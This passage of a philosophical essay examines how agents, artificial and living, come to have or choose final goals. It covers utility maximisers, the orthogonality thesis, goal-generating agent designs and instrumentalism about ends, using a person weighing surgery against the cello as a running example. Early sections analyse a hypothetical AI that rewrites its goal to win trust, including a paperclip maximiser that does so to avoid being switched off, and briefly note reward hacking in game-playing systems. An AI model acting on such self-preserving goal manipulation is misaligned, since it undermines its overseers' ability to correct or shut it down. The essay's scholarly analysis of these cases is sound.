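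This is a worst case. Tětek and colleagues also found that other imperfections are less dangerous. If the agent chooses perfectly but has a slightly inaccurate picture of its environment, or a slightly inaccurate version of the goal its designers intended, the possible loss doesn't grow over time. So a maximiser that makes small errors of choice can drift away from its goal. We could explain what caused the drift, but the maximiser would never have concluded that the new goal was better.

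A perfect maximiser can also change its goal deliberately, if having the new goal serves the old one. Omohundro listed three situations where this might happen. The agent might already have a preference about the form of its utility function. It might want to save the resources needed to store a large utility function. Or it might want to influence other agents, the case Miller and colleagues develop.

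They describe an AI that wants Alice to treat it nicely and promises to reward her if she does. Suppose the AI gains 10 units of utility if she is nice and loses 3 by giving her the reward. Once she has been nice, the AI does better by breaking its promise (10 units) than by keeping it (7 units). Alice can predict this, so she is mean and the AI gets nothing. Now suppose Alice first sees the AI change its utility function so that it loses 5 units if it breaks a promise. Breaking the promise would then leave it with 5 units, and keeping it would leave it with 7. Alice can therefore trust the promise, so she is nice. By changing its goal, the AI gets 7 units as measured by its original goal, instead of none.

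An AI gains from changing its goal in this way only if other agents can affect what it gets and can see at least part of its utility function. A reputation for honesty can sometimes serve the same purpose, but it's less useful to an AI that can rewrite itself. Such an AI has less to lose by breaking a promise, because it could win back trust by changing its goal again.

The new goal is genuine, and it may later lead the agent to act against the old one. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that changes its goal to give equal weight to its programmers' desires so that they won't switch it off. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. Its original goal would then have favoured a return to single-minded paperclip production, but that goal no longer determines what it does.

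This is the closest that a utility maximiser comes to choosing a final goal. The agent compares possible goals, has a reason for picking one, and afterwards pursues it partly for its own sake. But it picks the new goal as a means to the old one. Ana could use this method if she already wanted something else above all, such as a happy marriage, and thought that loving the cello would help her get it. If surgery and the cello are what she cares about most, she can't use it, because she has no further goal by which to compare them.

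### Intelligence and final goals

If a maximiser judges every change by the goal it has, becoming more intelligent should help it achieve that goal but not lead it to choose a better one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a general version of this idea in 2012 as the *orthogonality thesis*: nearly any level of intelligence, meaning skill at achieving goals of any kind, could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. His example is a machine far more intelligent than any human that turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

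Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the thesis. On the weak version, for nearly any combination of intelligence and goal, there is some environment in which an agent could have both. On the strong version, nearly every combination is possible in every environment. Their argument about promises counts only against the strong version. If many equally powerful AIs had to win one another's trust to survive, they might all end up with almost the same goal, and one that kept caring mainly about paperclips wouldn't last. But an AI much more powerful than everything around it could keep any goal.

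Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* defends the thesis against philosophers who doubt that a superintelligence could have terrible goals. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that people can reconsider whether their goals make sense, so anything more intelligent than people could do so too. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. Dung replies that an agent can understand morality without caring about it. A paperclip maximiser might write excellent ethics papers and know that it ought to spare us. But if paperclips are all it wants, neither this knowledge nor its ability to reconsider its goals gives it a motive to change.

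Another objection is that a superintelligence could presumably discover objective moral truths, if there are any, and would then be motivated to act morally. The second step relies on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of those who work on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism.

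Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists can accept that a machine might tell us that killing is wrong and then kill everyone without hesitation. They can say that the machine wasn't sincerely judging that killing is wrong, however well it used the words. This seems right, but as Dung remarks, "This is not comforting", since the machine would still kill us.

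His defence is weaker for people, who often seem to reflect on their final goals and change them. Dung's first reply is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. But then neither surgery nor music would be a final goal for Ana, though she seems to want each for its own sake, and it's hard to see how a drive for oxygen would help her decide between them. His second reply is that perhaps people do revise their final goals and AI systems differ from us, because a process separate from their intelligence sets their goals. This reply allows that the thesis may be false of human beings.

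Dung supports the second reply with evidence from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to earn as much reward as possible under a rule they have written. The same methods can produce great skill under very different rules. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because a badly written rule rewarded this. Dung leaves open whether developers could also use almost any reward to train a system to handle a wide range of complex tasks in the real world. If they couldn't, very general intelligence would put some limits on an agent's goals.

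The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it does not imply that all final goals are equally good. Someone who accepts it can still believe that making paperclips is worthless, and that a paperclip maximiser is making a terrible mistake that its intelligence does nothing to correct.

### Starting out with a goal

People sometimes draw a stronger conclusion, that no final goal is more rational than any other. The blog post *Rationality-related things I don't know as of 2023* (2023) says that rationality seems to tell you how to achieve your goals but not which final goals to pick. In an online discussion of the post, one participant replied that you don't pick your final goals, but start out with them, and that they give the word "should" its meaning. This participant took the orthogonality thesis to imply that no set of final goals is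 the rational one to have.

Another participant objected, "That's descriptive, not normative." Even if a perfectly rational agent never changed its final goals, that would describe how such an agent behaves, not what anyone should do. If there is an objective morality, we should follow it instead of making paperclips, whatever we started out wanting. Human beings also aren't perfectly rational, and they do change their values.

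I can start out with a goal and still have reason to give it up, so the objection succeeds against any attempt to infer "you should pursue this goal" from "you started with it". The claim about the meaning of "should" is separate. In a third participant's version, "you should do X" means that X would best serve some final value the speaker assumes you have. If the word never means anything else, people can ask whether you should have your final values only by judging some of them by others. The objector needs "should" to have a further meaning. An objective morality would supply one, but the discussion didn't establish that objective morality exists.

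The narrower meaning of "should" also gives less guidance than it seems to. On a common reading of the requirement to take the means to one's ends, a person who wants to be a surgeon can satisfy it either by going to medical school or by giving up that goal.

Some participants doubted that people start out with fixed final goals. One compared final goals to axioms, which we choose first and can replace, though replacing them changes everything that depends on them. The participant who had said we start out with our final goals agreed that people often see themselves as somewhere in between. They want some things for their own sake but don't have a perfect, unchangeable set of values, and working out how such in-between states function is a task for agent foundations.

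### Minds without a fixed goal

In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist goes further and asks why we should expect even very intelligent machines to have this structure. In much writing about advanced AI, the imagined mind has a fixed final goal in an outer layer, or wrapper, and all its abilities inside. The wrapper controls when each ability is used, and nothing inside changes the wrapper. Such a mind might contain a brilliant routine for winning at chess, but it would play only when playing served the fixed goal. People, the most obvious example of general intelligence we have, don't seem to work like this.

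Omohundro argues that an agent with changeable goals would build itself a wrapper, because it would see that its present goals will do better if it keeps them. This doesn't answer the challenge, because it is the reasoning of a realistic agent, which judges everything by its present goals. Ana might prefer to stay open to changing her mind, because she suspects that at forty she will understand music and medicine better than she does now. A theorem about realistic agents doesn't show that she is being irrational.

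Even if we doubt that minds have wrappers, we still need to explain how their goals change. Suppose Ana has always wanted to be famous, and she gives this up after noticing how badly it makes her treat her friends. She has used her concern for her friends to criticise her ambition. In a different mood, she might have used her ambition to criticise the evenings she spends with them. A mind without a fixed goal could make either change. To explain which one she makes, we need to know how her concerns affect each other and what happens when they conflict. Knowing that she could make either change also doesn't help her decide which would be an improvement.

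## Machines and organisms that generate their own goals

A mind with no fixed final goal still needs a source of goals. Computer scientists have designed mechanisms that give artificial agents goals, and philosophers and biologists have looked for similar mechanisms in living things. Their theories address the causal question most directly because they describe how an agent comes to have a particular goal it did not already have.

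### Motivations that produce goals

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) sorts things into three levels. An *object* is anything that has features and can do something, even if it can only hold other things up. An *agent* is an object with at least one goal. An *autonomous agent* is an agent with at least one motivation.

On this definition, a thing can be an agent just because it serves somebody's purpose. A coffee cup that nobody is using is only an object. When I fill it, it becomes my agent for storing coffee, and if I turn it upside down on a stack of papers, it becomes my agent for keeping them in place. Luck and d'Inverno think the cup satisfies my goal without literally having one itself. But I might be fetching the coffee for my boss, who wants it for a client. If every agent got its goals from another agent, we could never fully explain where a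 goal came from. Luck and d'Inverno conclude that some agents must generate their own goals, and that motivations make this possible.

Luck and d'Inverno define a motivation as "any desire or preference that can lead to the generation and adoption of goals", and add that it affects how the agent pursues them. Greed, for example, can give someone the goal of robbing a bank, though it doesn't itself describe a state of the world. They call motivations non-derivative, meaning that the agent doesn't derive them from anything higher. Their example of an autonomous agent is a factory robot with three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (keeping up its power level) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). The robot normally fits tyres, but it generates the goal of recharging when its power runs low and the goal of pausing when it is about to overheat.

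They left open how a motivation turns into a goal, and Luck and d'Inverno (1998) proposed a mechanism in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*. Each motivation has a strength, which may be constant or vary with the agent's condition. The agent calculates how well each set of possible goals would serve its motivations, given the goals it already has, and adopts the best set. It can also drop goals when that would help more. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the robot's goals serves one motivation and has a score equal to that motivation's strength. In the morning, achievement is at 6, hunger at 2 and self-preservation at 1, so the robot fits tyres. By the afternoon hunger has risen to 8, so the robot recharges, even if nothing in its surroundings has changed.

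In the 1998 model, though, the robot retrieves both goals from a stored list, called the goal base, rather than inventing them. If leaving the factory isn't on the list, the robot can never have that goal, however strong its motivations become. Somebody also has to write the function that scores the goals.

The theory seems more promising for people, who clearly get goals from standing concerns such as ambition, curiosity and fear. But it becomes empty if we say that Ana took up the cello because she had a motivation towards the cello, which only renames what we wanted to explain. To explain her choice, the motivation has to account for other things she does as well. If a love of mastering difficult physical skills explains her cello playing, her interest in surgery and her years of juggling, we have learned something about how she comes by her goals.

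### Choosing from an existing list

Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) had already argued in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* that an autonomous agent must be able to choose which of its goals to pursue, but doesn't need to create new ones. If a system can choose between watching television at home and going to the cinema, they would consider its choice autonomous, even if it had both goals from the start.

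Covrigaru and Lindsay ask why people readily call a dog autonomous but not a chess computer, which can do something far more difficult. Giving the computer eyes and hands to move the pieces would make it seem more alive, but most people would still rank it below a fish. They think this is because the computer has only one top-level goal, winning the game, and all its subgoals, such as capturing a bishop, depend on it. In their view, an autonomous system needs several top-level goals that it could pursue independently of one another.

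Some of these goals should also be *homeostatic*, meaning the system never finishes with them. A boy asked to do the dishes achieves his goal when the sink is empty, but a maid told to make sure there are always clean dishes in the cupboards has a goal with no end, which gives her a new goal of washing up every time the cupboards run low. Homeostatic goals are very close to what Luck and d'Inverno call motivations. Luck and d'Inverno say that motivations don't describe states of affairs, but they define the robot's hunger as maintaining its power level, which sounds like one of Covrigaru and Lindsay's homeostatic goals.

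Covrigaru and Lindsay give two reasons for not making new goals a requirement for autonomy. The first is that new goals are too easy to acquire. The Unix operating system acquires one whenever a user starts a program, and a machine could generate goals at random, but this wouldn't make either of them autonomous. The second is that truly new goals are impossible in a deterministic system. Such a system can only accept a goal from outside or create a subgoal of one it already has, so its initial structure in some way determines every goal it will have. They apply this to living things too, since they assume that dogs and people are deterministic.

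The second reason is weaker than the first. A goal that comes from outside depends on what the agent encounters as well as on how it started. A means can also become an end, as Castelfranchi noted. In their review of earlier work, Luck and d'Inverno describe the philosopher Aaron Sloman's idea that this can happen when an agent loses track of why it was pursuing a subgoal. Suppose Ana took up the cello to annoy her brother and still plays years after he moved away. Playing may now be a final goal for her, although a love of music was not part of her initial structure and did not come from her brother.

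It is harder to say what choosing from the list involves. A vacuum cleaner might have two permanent goals, a clean floor and a full battery, and toss an electronic coin every hour to decide which to pursue. It would have several top-level goals, some of them homeostatic, and switch between them. Covrigaru and Lindsay could answer that it lacks other features they list, such as selective attention and the ability to cope with varied surroundings. They also think that autonomy comes in degrees and depends partly on the observer's perception. But a better camera and a wider range of movements wouldn't turn the coin toss into a choice. Luck and d'Inverno have an advantage here, because their robot has a reason to recharge, namely that its power is low.

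### Setting goals in order to learn

Researchers in reinforcement learning call an agent *autotelic* if it sets its own goals. An autotelic agent doesn't need a complete list of goals in advance. For example, a robot arm that can refer to ten objects and three relations ("on top of", "next to" and "inside") could combine them into 10 × 9 × 3 = 270 goals, such as "put the cup on top of the book", without anyone having written them down. Some will be impossible, and the arm needs a way to decide which ones to practise.

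One possible rule is to practise whatever it is currently getting better at. The arm keeps a record of how often it succeeds at each goal, compares its recent success rate with the earlier one, and picks its next goal with a probability proportional to the improvement. Suppose it has tried three goals:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Progress | Probability of choosing it next |
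|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a thrown ball | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Stack two blocks | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20/0.21 ≈ 95% |
| Push a block | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01/0.21 ≈ 5% |

The arm spends almost all its time on stacking, because catching is still too hard for it and pushing has become too easy. When it can stack reliably, its progress will slow and it will move on. Nobody has to judge when stacking is at the right level of difficulty for it.

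The rule has problems that a designer must fix. The arm will never try to catch a ball again, even if stacking has improved its aim enough that it could now learn to. The designer could fix this by having the arm choose a goal at random on one attempt in ten. Catching would then get about 3 per cent of the attempts, stacking 89 per cent and pushing 8 per cent. Luck can also look like progress. If the arm tries to make a coin land heads and succeeds 4 times out of 10, then 6 times out of 10, its record will match the one for stacking. It would need more tosses to detect that it isn't learning.

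The rule is a good causal explanation of what the arm does next, and it doesn't refer to any particular goal. But the designer still supplies the words from which the arm builds its goals, a test of success for each one, and the rule that favours progress. The arm also relates to its goals very differently from Ana. Once it can stack blocks perfectly, the rule no longer favours stacking, whereas a cellist may play the same suite every morning for thirty years because she loves it. Ana is already good at the cello and has never done surgery. If she chose by this rule, she would probably go to medical school, where she would improve faster, and give up surgery as soon as she became competent at it.

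People may well follow something like this rule when they decide which puzzle to try next. An experimenter could test this by letting them choose freely among tasks and checking whether they prefer the ones they are getting better at. Even if they do, the rule would better explain how Ana plans an evening's practice than why she wants a life in music.

### Goals that keep an organism alive

A robot arm would be in no danger if it stopped pursuing its goals, but a bacterium would soon die if it stopped pursuing food. Several theorists think goals originally come from this need to act in order to survive. *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation* (Djedovic, 2020) sets out their theory in detail before criticising it.

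An organism falls apart unless it keeps taking in matter and energy to rebuild itself. Its parts depend on one another to continue existing. For example, a cell's membrane holds together the chemical reactions that repair the membrane. The organism can therefore survive only within a range of conditions. Ezequiel Di Paolo calls an organism adaptive if it can detect that it is drifting towards the edge of this range and act to turn back. Djedovic adapts a definition from Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, on which a system is an agent if it changes how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help to maintain itself.

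We can explain a bacterium's goals by what it needs to continue existing. It must keep its metabolism going, and its metabolism runs on sugar, so it has the goal of reaching places with more sugar. To get there, it has to move its flagella in the right way. The standard by which its actions succeed or fail therefore comes from its own continued existence rather than from a designer. A thermostat, by contrast, continues to exist even if it fails to keep the room warm.

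A related theory, *active inference*, assumes that an organism has to stay within a narrow range of states, and treats any departure from that range as a kind of surprise. The organism can reduce surprise by correcting its expectations or by acting to make them come true. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) derives two general drives from this. Curiosity leads the organism to situations it predicts badly, so that it can learn from them. Empowerment leads it to situations where it has many options and can rely on their results. Empowerment is measured as the uncertainty about what will happen next minus the uncertainty that remains once we know what the organism does. If each of two buttons always opens a different door, empowerment is 1 bit. If the doors open at random whichever button the organism presses, empowerment is 0.

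Kapelko admits that this definition of agency has "rather weak formal grounds" and doesn't explain what determines the balance between the two drives. The drives might still describe part of Ana's situation. A drive to keep her options open would explain why she keeps putting off the decision, but not why she finally makes it, since either career will rule out most of those options.

The main objection to grounding goals in survival is that many goals don't serve it. Djedovic mentions addiction, which harms survival, and animals that move about or play for the sake of it. One reply comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that an animal with feelings tries to preserve itself as a feeling animal, so feeling, which began as a means of survival, becomes part of what the animal tries to preserve. Di Paolo and his colleagues similarly suggest that habits can maintain themselves much as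 cells do. For example, practising the cello gives Ana skills, friends and an urge to play, which all lead her to practise more, until the habit takes over a large part of her life.

Djedovic doubts that this reply works. We can use physics and chemistry to identify which structures in a cell maintain one another. Nobody has given a comparable test for habits, and it is hard to see where a habit's boundary would be, since Ana's also involves a cello and a room to play it in. Djedovic instead drops the requirement that a goal be good for the agent. Any state that a system reliably reaches by adjusting to its circumstances can be its goal. If someone wants to get drunk, that goal requires her to drink the tequila on the table, whether or not getting drunk is a good idea.

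This allows for addiction and play. But it gives up the theory's most attractive claim, that an organism's need to survive explains why it has goals and which ones it has. Djedovic's version helps us recognise a goal but doesn't explain where the goal came from.

People who knowingly give up their lives are an even harder case. We might call addiction a malfunction, but a hunger striker can plan her strike for months, understand exactly what it will do to her, and refuse food that is within reach. One could say she is maintaining something larger, such as her people or her movement, but then her goal isn't maintaining her. One could also say she is maintaining her identity as someone who doesn't give in, but her death will end that too, except in other people's memories. The most plausible reply is that the need to survive explains how living things first came to have goals, and that some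 later developed goals that don't depend on it. I think this is probably true, but then the need to survive can't explain why the hunger striker chose her cause.

### Competing goals

Desmond argues in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* that an organism acts as an agent only when its inherited goals conflict and natural selection hasn't settled what it should do. Reaching a goal isn't enough. If natural selection has already settled how a bird will respond to the shortening days, the bird causes its own migration no more than a robot lawnmower causes its own mowing.

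Desmond's example is a gazelle that is grazing when a lion approaches. It has evolved to eat and to run away from predators, but it can't do both at once. For a moment the two goals are balanced, and then one outweighs the other. The point at which this happens depends on details such as how hungry the gazelle is, how fast it can run, how good the grass is, and whether it has young nearby. Desmond compares this to a judge who has to weigh everything about a case before choosing a sentence. A judge who always follows a party line isn't deliberating, because his ideology already determines the sentence. Neither is a judge who applies a table that takes 25 per cent off for three mitigating factors and 30 per cent off for four, because whoever wrote the table did the deliberating. Desmond says the same of an agent that maximises utility, because once it has a number for every option and a rule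 to choose the highest, it has nothing left to deliberate about.

The underlying model comes from physics. Above a certain temperature, the tiny magnets in a piece of iron have no preferred direction. When the iron cools below that temperature, whole regions of them line up, although nothing outside the iron determines the direction. Physicists call this *symmetry breaking*. Desmond suggests that the gazelle breaks a symmetry between its goals in a similar way.

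A rock that teeters on a ledge and falls to the left also breaks a symmetry, but nobody thinks it chose to. Desmond answers that Newton's laws already determined how the rock would fall. But the laws of physics also apply to gazelles, and Desmond accepts that something the gazelle sees or hears will always tip the balance, since an action that nothing tipped would just be noise. The proposed difference is that we explain an organism's behaviour by what designed it, and in this case natural selection didn't design the response. This doesn't show that the gazelle is responsible for it, because the gazelle's early experiences or chance variations in how its brain grew might have determined the response.

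The gazelle might also have inherited a rule for this situation, such as "move away a little and see whether the lion follows". Desmond agrees that such a gazelle would only seem to deliberate, and thinks we have to decide case by case. Peahens, for example, respond to at least six visible features of a peacock's train, and they nearly always reject males with too few eyespots. Above that minimum, no single feature predicts which males they will accept. One male in a study mated nine times, and nobody knows why. This fits the idea that each peahen weighs up the whole bird, but also the idea that she follows an inherited rule too complicated for researchers to have found yet.

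Desmond argues, more ambitiously, that no such rule could cover everything an organism does. Theorists have proved that when an agent has only partial and unreliable information, some questions about its decision problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers all of them correctly. Animals face such problems constantly. But the proof doesn't show that an animal's behaviour is beyond any algorithm, because the animal doesn't solve every such problem either. A gazelle that always ran when a lion came within fifty metres would be following a very simple rule, even though its information was partial and unreliable.

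The model describes Ana's difficulty better than a theory with a single goal can. She has two conflicting goals, nothing has settled in advance which one she will pursue, and small details of her situation may decide it. But Desmond takes the gazelle's goals as given. The gazelle can't decide to care less about eating, and Desmond explains only which of its goals it pursues.

### A separate law for goals

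Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and determining one's own actions in the sense philosophers mean when they discuss free will and responsibility. Their formalization is meant to reach the highest level without breaking any law of physics.

Mental states seem to depend on the brain much as a picture on a screen depends on its pixels. The picture can't change unless some pixels do. Philosophers call this *supervenience*, and it raises the worry that mental states cause nothing themselves, because the brain already accounts for everything they seem to cause. Ohmura and colleagues respond by adding a list of symbols that doesn't supervene on the lower level. The list specifies an equation and changes by its own law. The lower level uses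 feedback to adjust itself until the equation is true.

A toy version shows how this can produce a goal. Let X be the operation of doubling a number, and let Y be the operation of adding some amount y, which the lower level can adjust. Suppose the current equation states that the order of X and Y makes no difference. If we start with the number 3, then

Y first, then X: 2 × (3 + y) = 6 + 2y
X first, then Y: (2 × 3) + y = 6 + y

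The two results differ by y, so the lower level reduces y to 0. The law at the upper level then changes the equation, so that doing X (doubling) and then Y (adding y) must equal doing X twice. Starting from 3, the first gives 6 + y and the second gives 12, so the lower level raises y to 6. The system's target has changed without anyone outside it supplying the new one.

Ohmura and colleagues identify the upper law with the "I" that starts an action, which seems to credit the law with too much. A real device would have to store the list of symbols somewhere, perhaps in a few memory cells. If we include those cells in our description of the device, we can write both laws as a single larger one, and the "I" becomes a slower-changing part of the mechanism. A self may be no more than that, but nothing in the equations supports this view.

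They also acknowledge that it is "not yet fully clear" how a system could determine "meaningful" goals internally, a gap that matters more here. Their law can generate endless equations, but so could a law that shuffled the symbols at random, and neither would explain why one equation was worth making true.

### The rule that does the choosing

All of these theories explain an agent's goals by something the agent already had: a motivation, a list, a preference for progress, a need to survive or a law. If the agent chose that too, it must have used some further rule, and we can ask whether it chose that rule. If it didn't, its goals rest on something it never chose.

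Luck and d'Inverno introduced motivations to stop a regress in which each goal comes from another agent. An unchosen motivation, such as an animal's hunger, is enough for that. It doesn't stop the regress that arises if the agent must also have chosen whatever selects its goals.

Suppose Ana picks the cello because she has decided to do whatever moves her most. She decided this because she thinks a life guided by feeling is more honest than one guided by calculation. As far as she can remember, she never chose to care about honesty. She could try to justify caring about it by saying that honesty moves her, but a cautious friend could use the same kind of circular reasoning to say that he values security because it is prudent, and prudence because it keeps him secure. Both sets of reasons are consistent, but Ana and her friend each had to accept one before it could support their choices.

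Ana might instead appeal to who she is. People often decide what to do by asking what a musician, a mother or a loyal friend would do in their place, and one such identity can determine many goals at once. But Ana thinks of herself both as a cellist and as the niece of a man who died on an operating table. These identities conflict over her career, just as her goals did. She also didn't choose her uncle, or her first cello when she was six.

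So choosing a goal has to start from something unchosen, but it can still be a real choice. Some people conclude instead that nobody ever really chooses a goal. If a real choice required us to have chosen everything that went into it, though, no being with a finite past could choose anything. We have good reason to distinguish someone who orders from a menu from someone who has to eat what she is given, and the distinction doesn't depend on whether she chose her sense of taste. Desmond makes a similar point about organisms: how an organism processes the influences on it is what matters, and being free of all influence would only make its behaviour random.

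This reply works, but it also applies to the factory robot, which selects a goal without having chosen its motivations. When hunger is at 8 and achievement is at 6, the robot recharges, and it has no way to consider whether hunger deserves an 8. Ana can consider whether her love of the cello deserves the weight she gives it, and her conclusion may change how strongly she feels it. She can also question the methods she uses to choose. As a child she believed whatever her teachers told her about her talent, without having chosen to. Then one of them flattered her to keep her fees, and she began to trust them less. Over a lifetime she could replace everything she started with in this way, although at each step she would rely on something she hadn't yet questioned.

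We can test the reply with the teacher who makes Ana love the cello because he wants a famous pupil. If it doesn't matter that our starting points are unchosen, why should it matter that he planted this one? She didn't choose her dislike of uncertainty about money either, and nobody thinks she should disown it for that reason. The difference may be that the teacher's influence worked only because she didn't know about it. That suggests an unchosen goal is her own if she would keep it after finding out how she came to have it. Her love of the cello fails this test if it disappears when she learns of his scheme, but passes if she is furious with him for a month and then goes back to practising. The condition seems about right for ordinary influences, but a cleverer teacher could have anticipated this and given her a love of the cello that would survive the discovery.

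## How people reason about final goals

Ana can ask whether her love of the cello deserves the weight she gives it, which the factory robot can't ask about its hunger. Many philosophers and economists would still deny that this is reasoning. They think she can reason about how to get into medical school or a conservatory, but not about whether to want something for its own sake.

### Reason as an instrument

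*Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) defines its subject as the view that people can be more or less rational in choosing means to their ends, but that the ends themselves can't be rational or irrational. David Hume gave the best-known statement of this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions" and that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz 2008) quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1954 that reason means choosing the right means to an end and has nothing to do with choosing ends. In 1983, Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited time and knowledge, called reason a gun for hire because it can serve any goal, good or bad.

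Instrumentalists can criticize desires more than these slogans suggest. Hume allowed that we can call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, or if it leads someone to choose means that won't work. If Ana wants to be a surgeon because she wrongly thinks surgeons go home at five, the desire may fade when she learns their real hours. But if she has corrected every such mistake and still wants both careers, an instrumentalist can only advise her to find out which she wants more.

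One can also argue for the view on the grounds that we judge a means by whether it serves its end, and a final goal apparently has no further end to serve.

### What an end consists of

Aristotle seems to agree with the instrumentalists, since he said that we deliberate about what contributes to ends, not about the ends themselves. However, something can contribute to an end without being a means to it in the usual sense. Practising scales leads to a career in music, whereas playing in a quartet is part of one. Schmidtz calls ends of the second sort *constitutive*. If someone wants aerobic exercise and goes for a two-mile run, the run is the exercise rather than something that leads to it.

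*Deliberation is of Ends* (Kolnai, 1962) rejects Aristotle's claim that we deliberate only about means. *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (Wiggins, 1980) reads Aristotle more generously, taking choice to include different specifications of a person's end. On this reading, someone who wants to live well and is working out what that would consist of is already deliberating about her end. *Function, Intuition and Ends in Aristotle's Ethics* (2006) disagrees, arguing that for Aristotle we grasp ends by wishing, a rational intuition more like seeing than like arguing.

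Schmidtz thinks that working out what a goal consists of isn't a way of reasoning about the goal. He points out that someone who is wondering if a maroon tie would go with his suit may never have questioned wearing the suit itself. But we know what a suit is before we choose the tie, and some goals aren't like that. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, Millgram (1993) calls happiness a "dummy goal" because nobody can look for means to it before settling what it would consist of. If one person's idea of a happy life is forty years of performing surgery and another's is forty years of string quartets, saying that they have the same goal tells us very little.

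Millgram uses this point against a common instrumentalist reply. Suppose a man wants a blender, thinks it over, and decides he would rather have a food processor. An instrumentalist can say that he wanted a kitchen appliance all along and has found a better one. But if he then thinks again and buys expensive spices, the instrumentalist has to say that he wanted something like excitement in the kitchen. Each time he changes his mind, the instrumentalist has to suppose that he already had a vaguer desire. The vaguest ones, such as a desire for happiness, fit whatever he does and can't guide him.

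### Making a vague goal specific

In *Specifying ends* (1994), the philosopher Henry Richardson proposes a way to reason about vague goals, which is to specify them by making them narrower. He presents specification as an alternative both to deducing an action from a rule and to finding means to an end. We can narrow our initial goals without contradicting ourselves because they don't have to cover every possible act.

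Suppose Ana's goal is to do something difficult with her hands that matters to other people. She writes down several more specific versions of it: operating on children, playing chamber music in small halls, and teaching the cello. She compares these with her other goals. According to Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, she should choose the version that makes all her goals fit together best, and a trained perception of her situation will help her notice which goals it affects.

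Ana also wants a steady income and never wants to be responsible for anybody's death. Music fits badly with the first of these goals, and surgery with the second. But when she thinks about her uncle, she realises that what she can't forgive is the carelessness she believes killed him. She therefore narrows that goal as well, to never causing a death through carelessness, and surgery now fits much better. She has changed two of her goals without looking for a means to anything.

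An instrumentalist might object that Ana can't rationally weigh goals this different because they have no common measure. According to *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Garver's review of Richardson's book, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wanted to deduce everything from a few general axioms, and Richardson replies that some of our firmest judgements about what to do are quite concrete. For instance, Ana may be surer that she shouldn't miss her sister's wedding for a concert than she is of any general principle about families and careers, so she can use that judgement to test such a principle.

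Richardson recognises a more basic objection, that people may change their ends while deliberating without doing so rationally. The standard of fit is meant to answer it, but a description of Ana's goals doesn't include the claim that they ought to fit together. Most people would accept a standard like this, since goals that constantly undermine one another are hard to live with. The goals that fit together best may not always be the best ones to have, though. Ana could make her goals fit perfectly by giving up the cello, surgery and her fear of causing a death, and wanting only a quiet life.

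### A goal of finding goals

Schmidtz accepts the instrumentalists' idea that we choose rationally by finding effective means to our ends, and tries to show that we can choose even final goals this way. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants to settle on a career but doesn't know which one. She decides on surgery, goes to medical school, and pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her goal of settling on a career *maieutic*, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by giving birth to other goals.

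Schmidtz argues that surgery need not be only Kate's means to having a career, because her reasons for choosing a goal can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. For example, he might have cultivated a love of writing to help him get a university job, and still want to write after he retires. Whether people's reasons change like this is an empirical question, but it seems likely that they often do. If Kate had become a surgeon only for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to continue. By contrast, her goal of settling on a career disappears as soon as she achieves it, and she can go on loving surgery without it.

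A utility maximiser that changes its goal to win someone's trust also adopts a final goal as a means. Ana seemed unable to do this because she had no further goal by which to compare surgery with the cello. Schmidtz would say she did have one, because she wanted something to live for.

Either career would fully achieve the goal of settling on a career, but people can have more or less to live for. Schmidtz suggests several things to look for:

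- The work should feel important. It often does when other people depend on us.
- She should be good at it. Kate enjoys playing jazz guitar, but her friends find it intolerable, so it will never give her a sense of competence.
- It should be hard enough. People who build model ships would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble.
- It shouldn't damage her ability to care about other things. A chess grandmaster may find chess supremely important partly because he has lost the capacity to find anything else important. He could be completely satisfied and still have less to live for than he might have had.

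Ana is talented at both surgery and music, and both careers are demanding. Patients would depend on her more than audiences would, which slightly favours surgery, but she may be more wholehearted about music. If she can't find a decisive reason, Schmidtz thinks that staying undecided will eventually do her too much harm, and that she should then pick one and hope to grow into it. Someone who can't decide between two good cars does the same. She would then have a reason to choose, but it wouldn't favour either career.

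This method relies on a prior goal of finding things to live for. Schmidtz tries to justify that goal too. Having things to live for strengthens our will to survive, which helps us do what most of us want from birth, to survive. Once we have final goals, surviving also helps us pursue them. He compares the original instinct to a launching pad that we leave behind. In the end, every goal in this circle has a reason.

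This circle is better than the one Ana's cautious friend used to justify security and prudence, because its links are claims about human psychology that evidence could support or refute. But a bad life could have the same structure. A gang may give a young man something to live for, which makes him more determined to survive, and surviving lets him go on serving the gang. Schmidtz can answer that he claims only that final goals can be rational *as choices*, not that the goals themselves are rational. He also admits that his argument doesn't work for someone who has no wish to live, unless some other desire, perhaps for happiness, can take the place of that wish.

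### Goals for an afternoon

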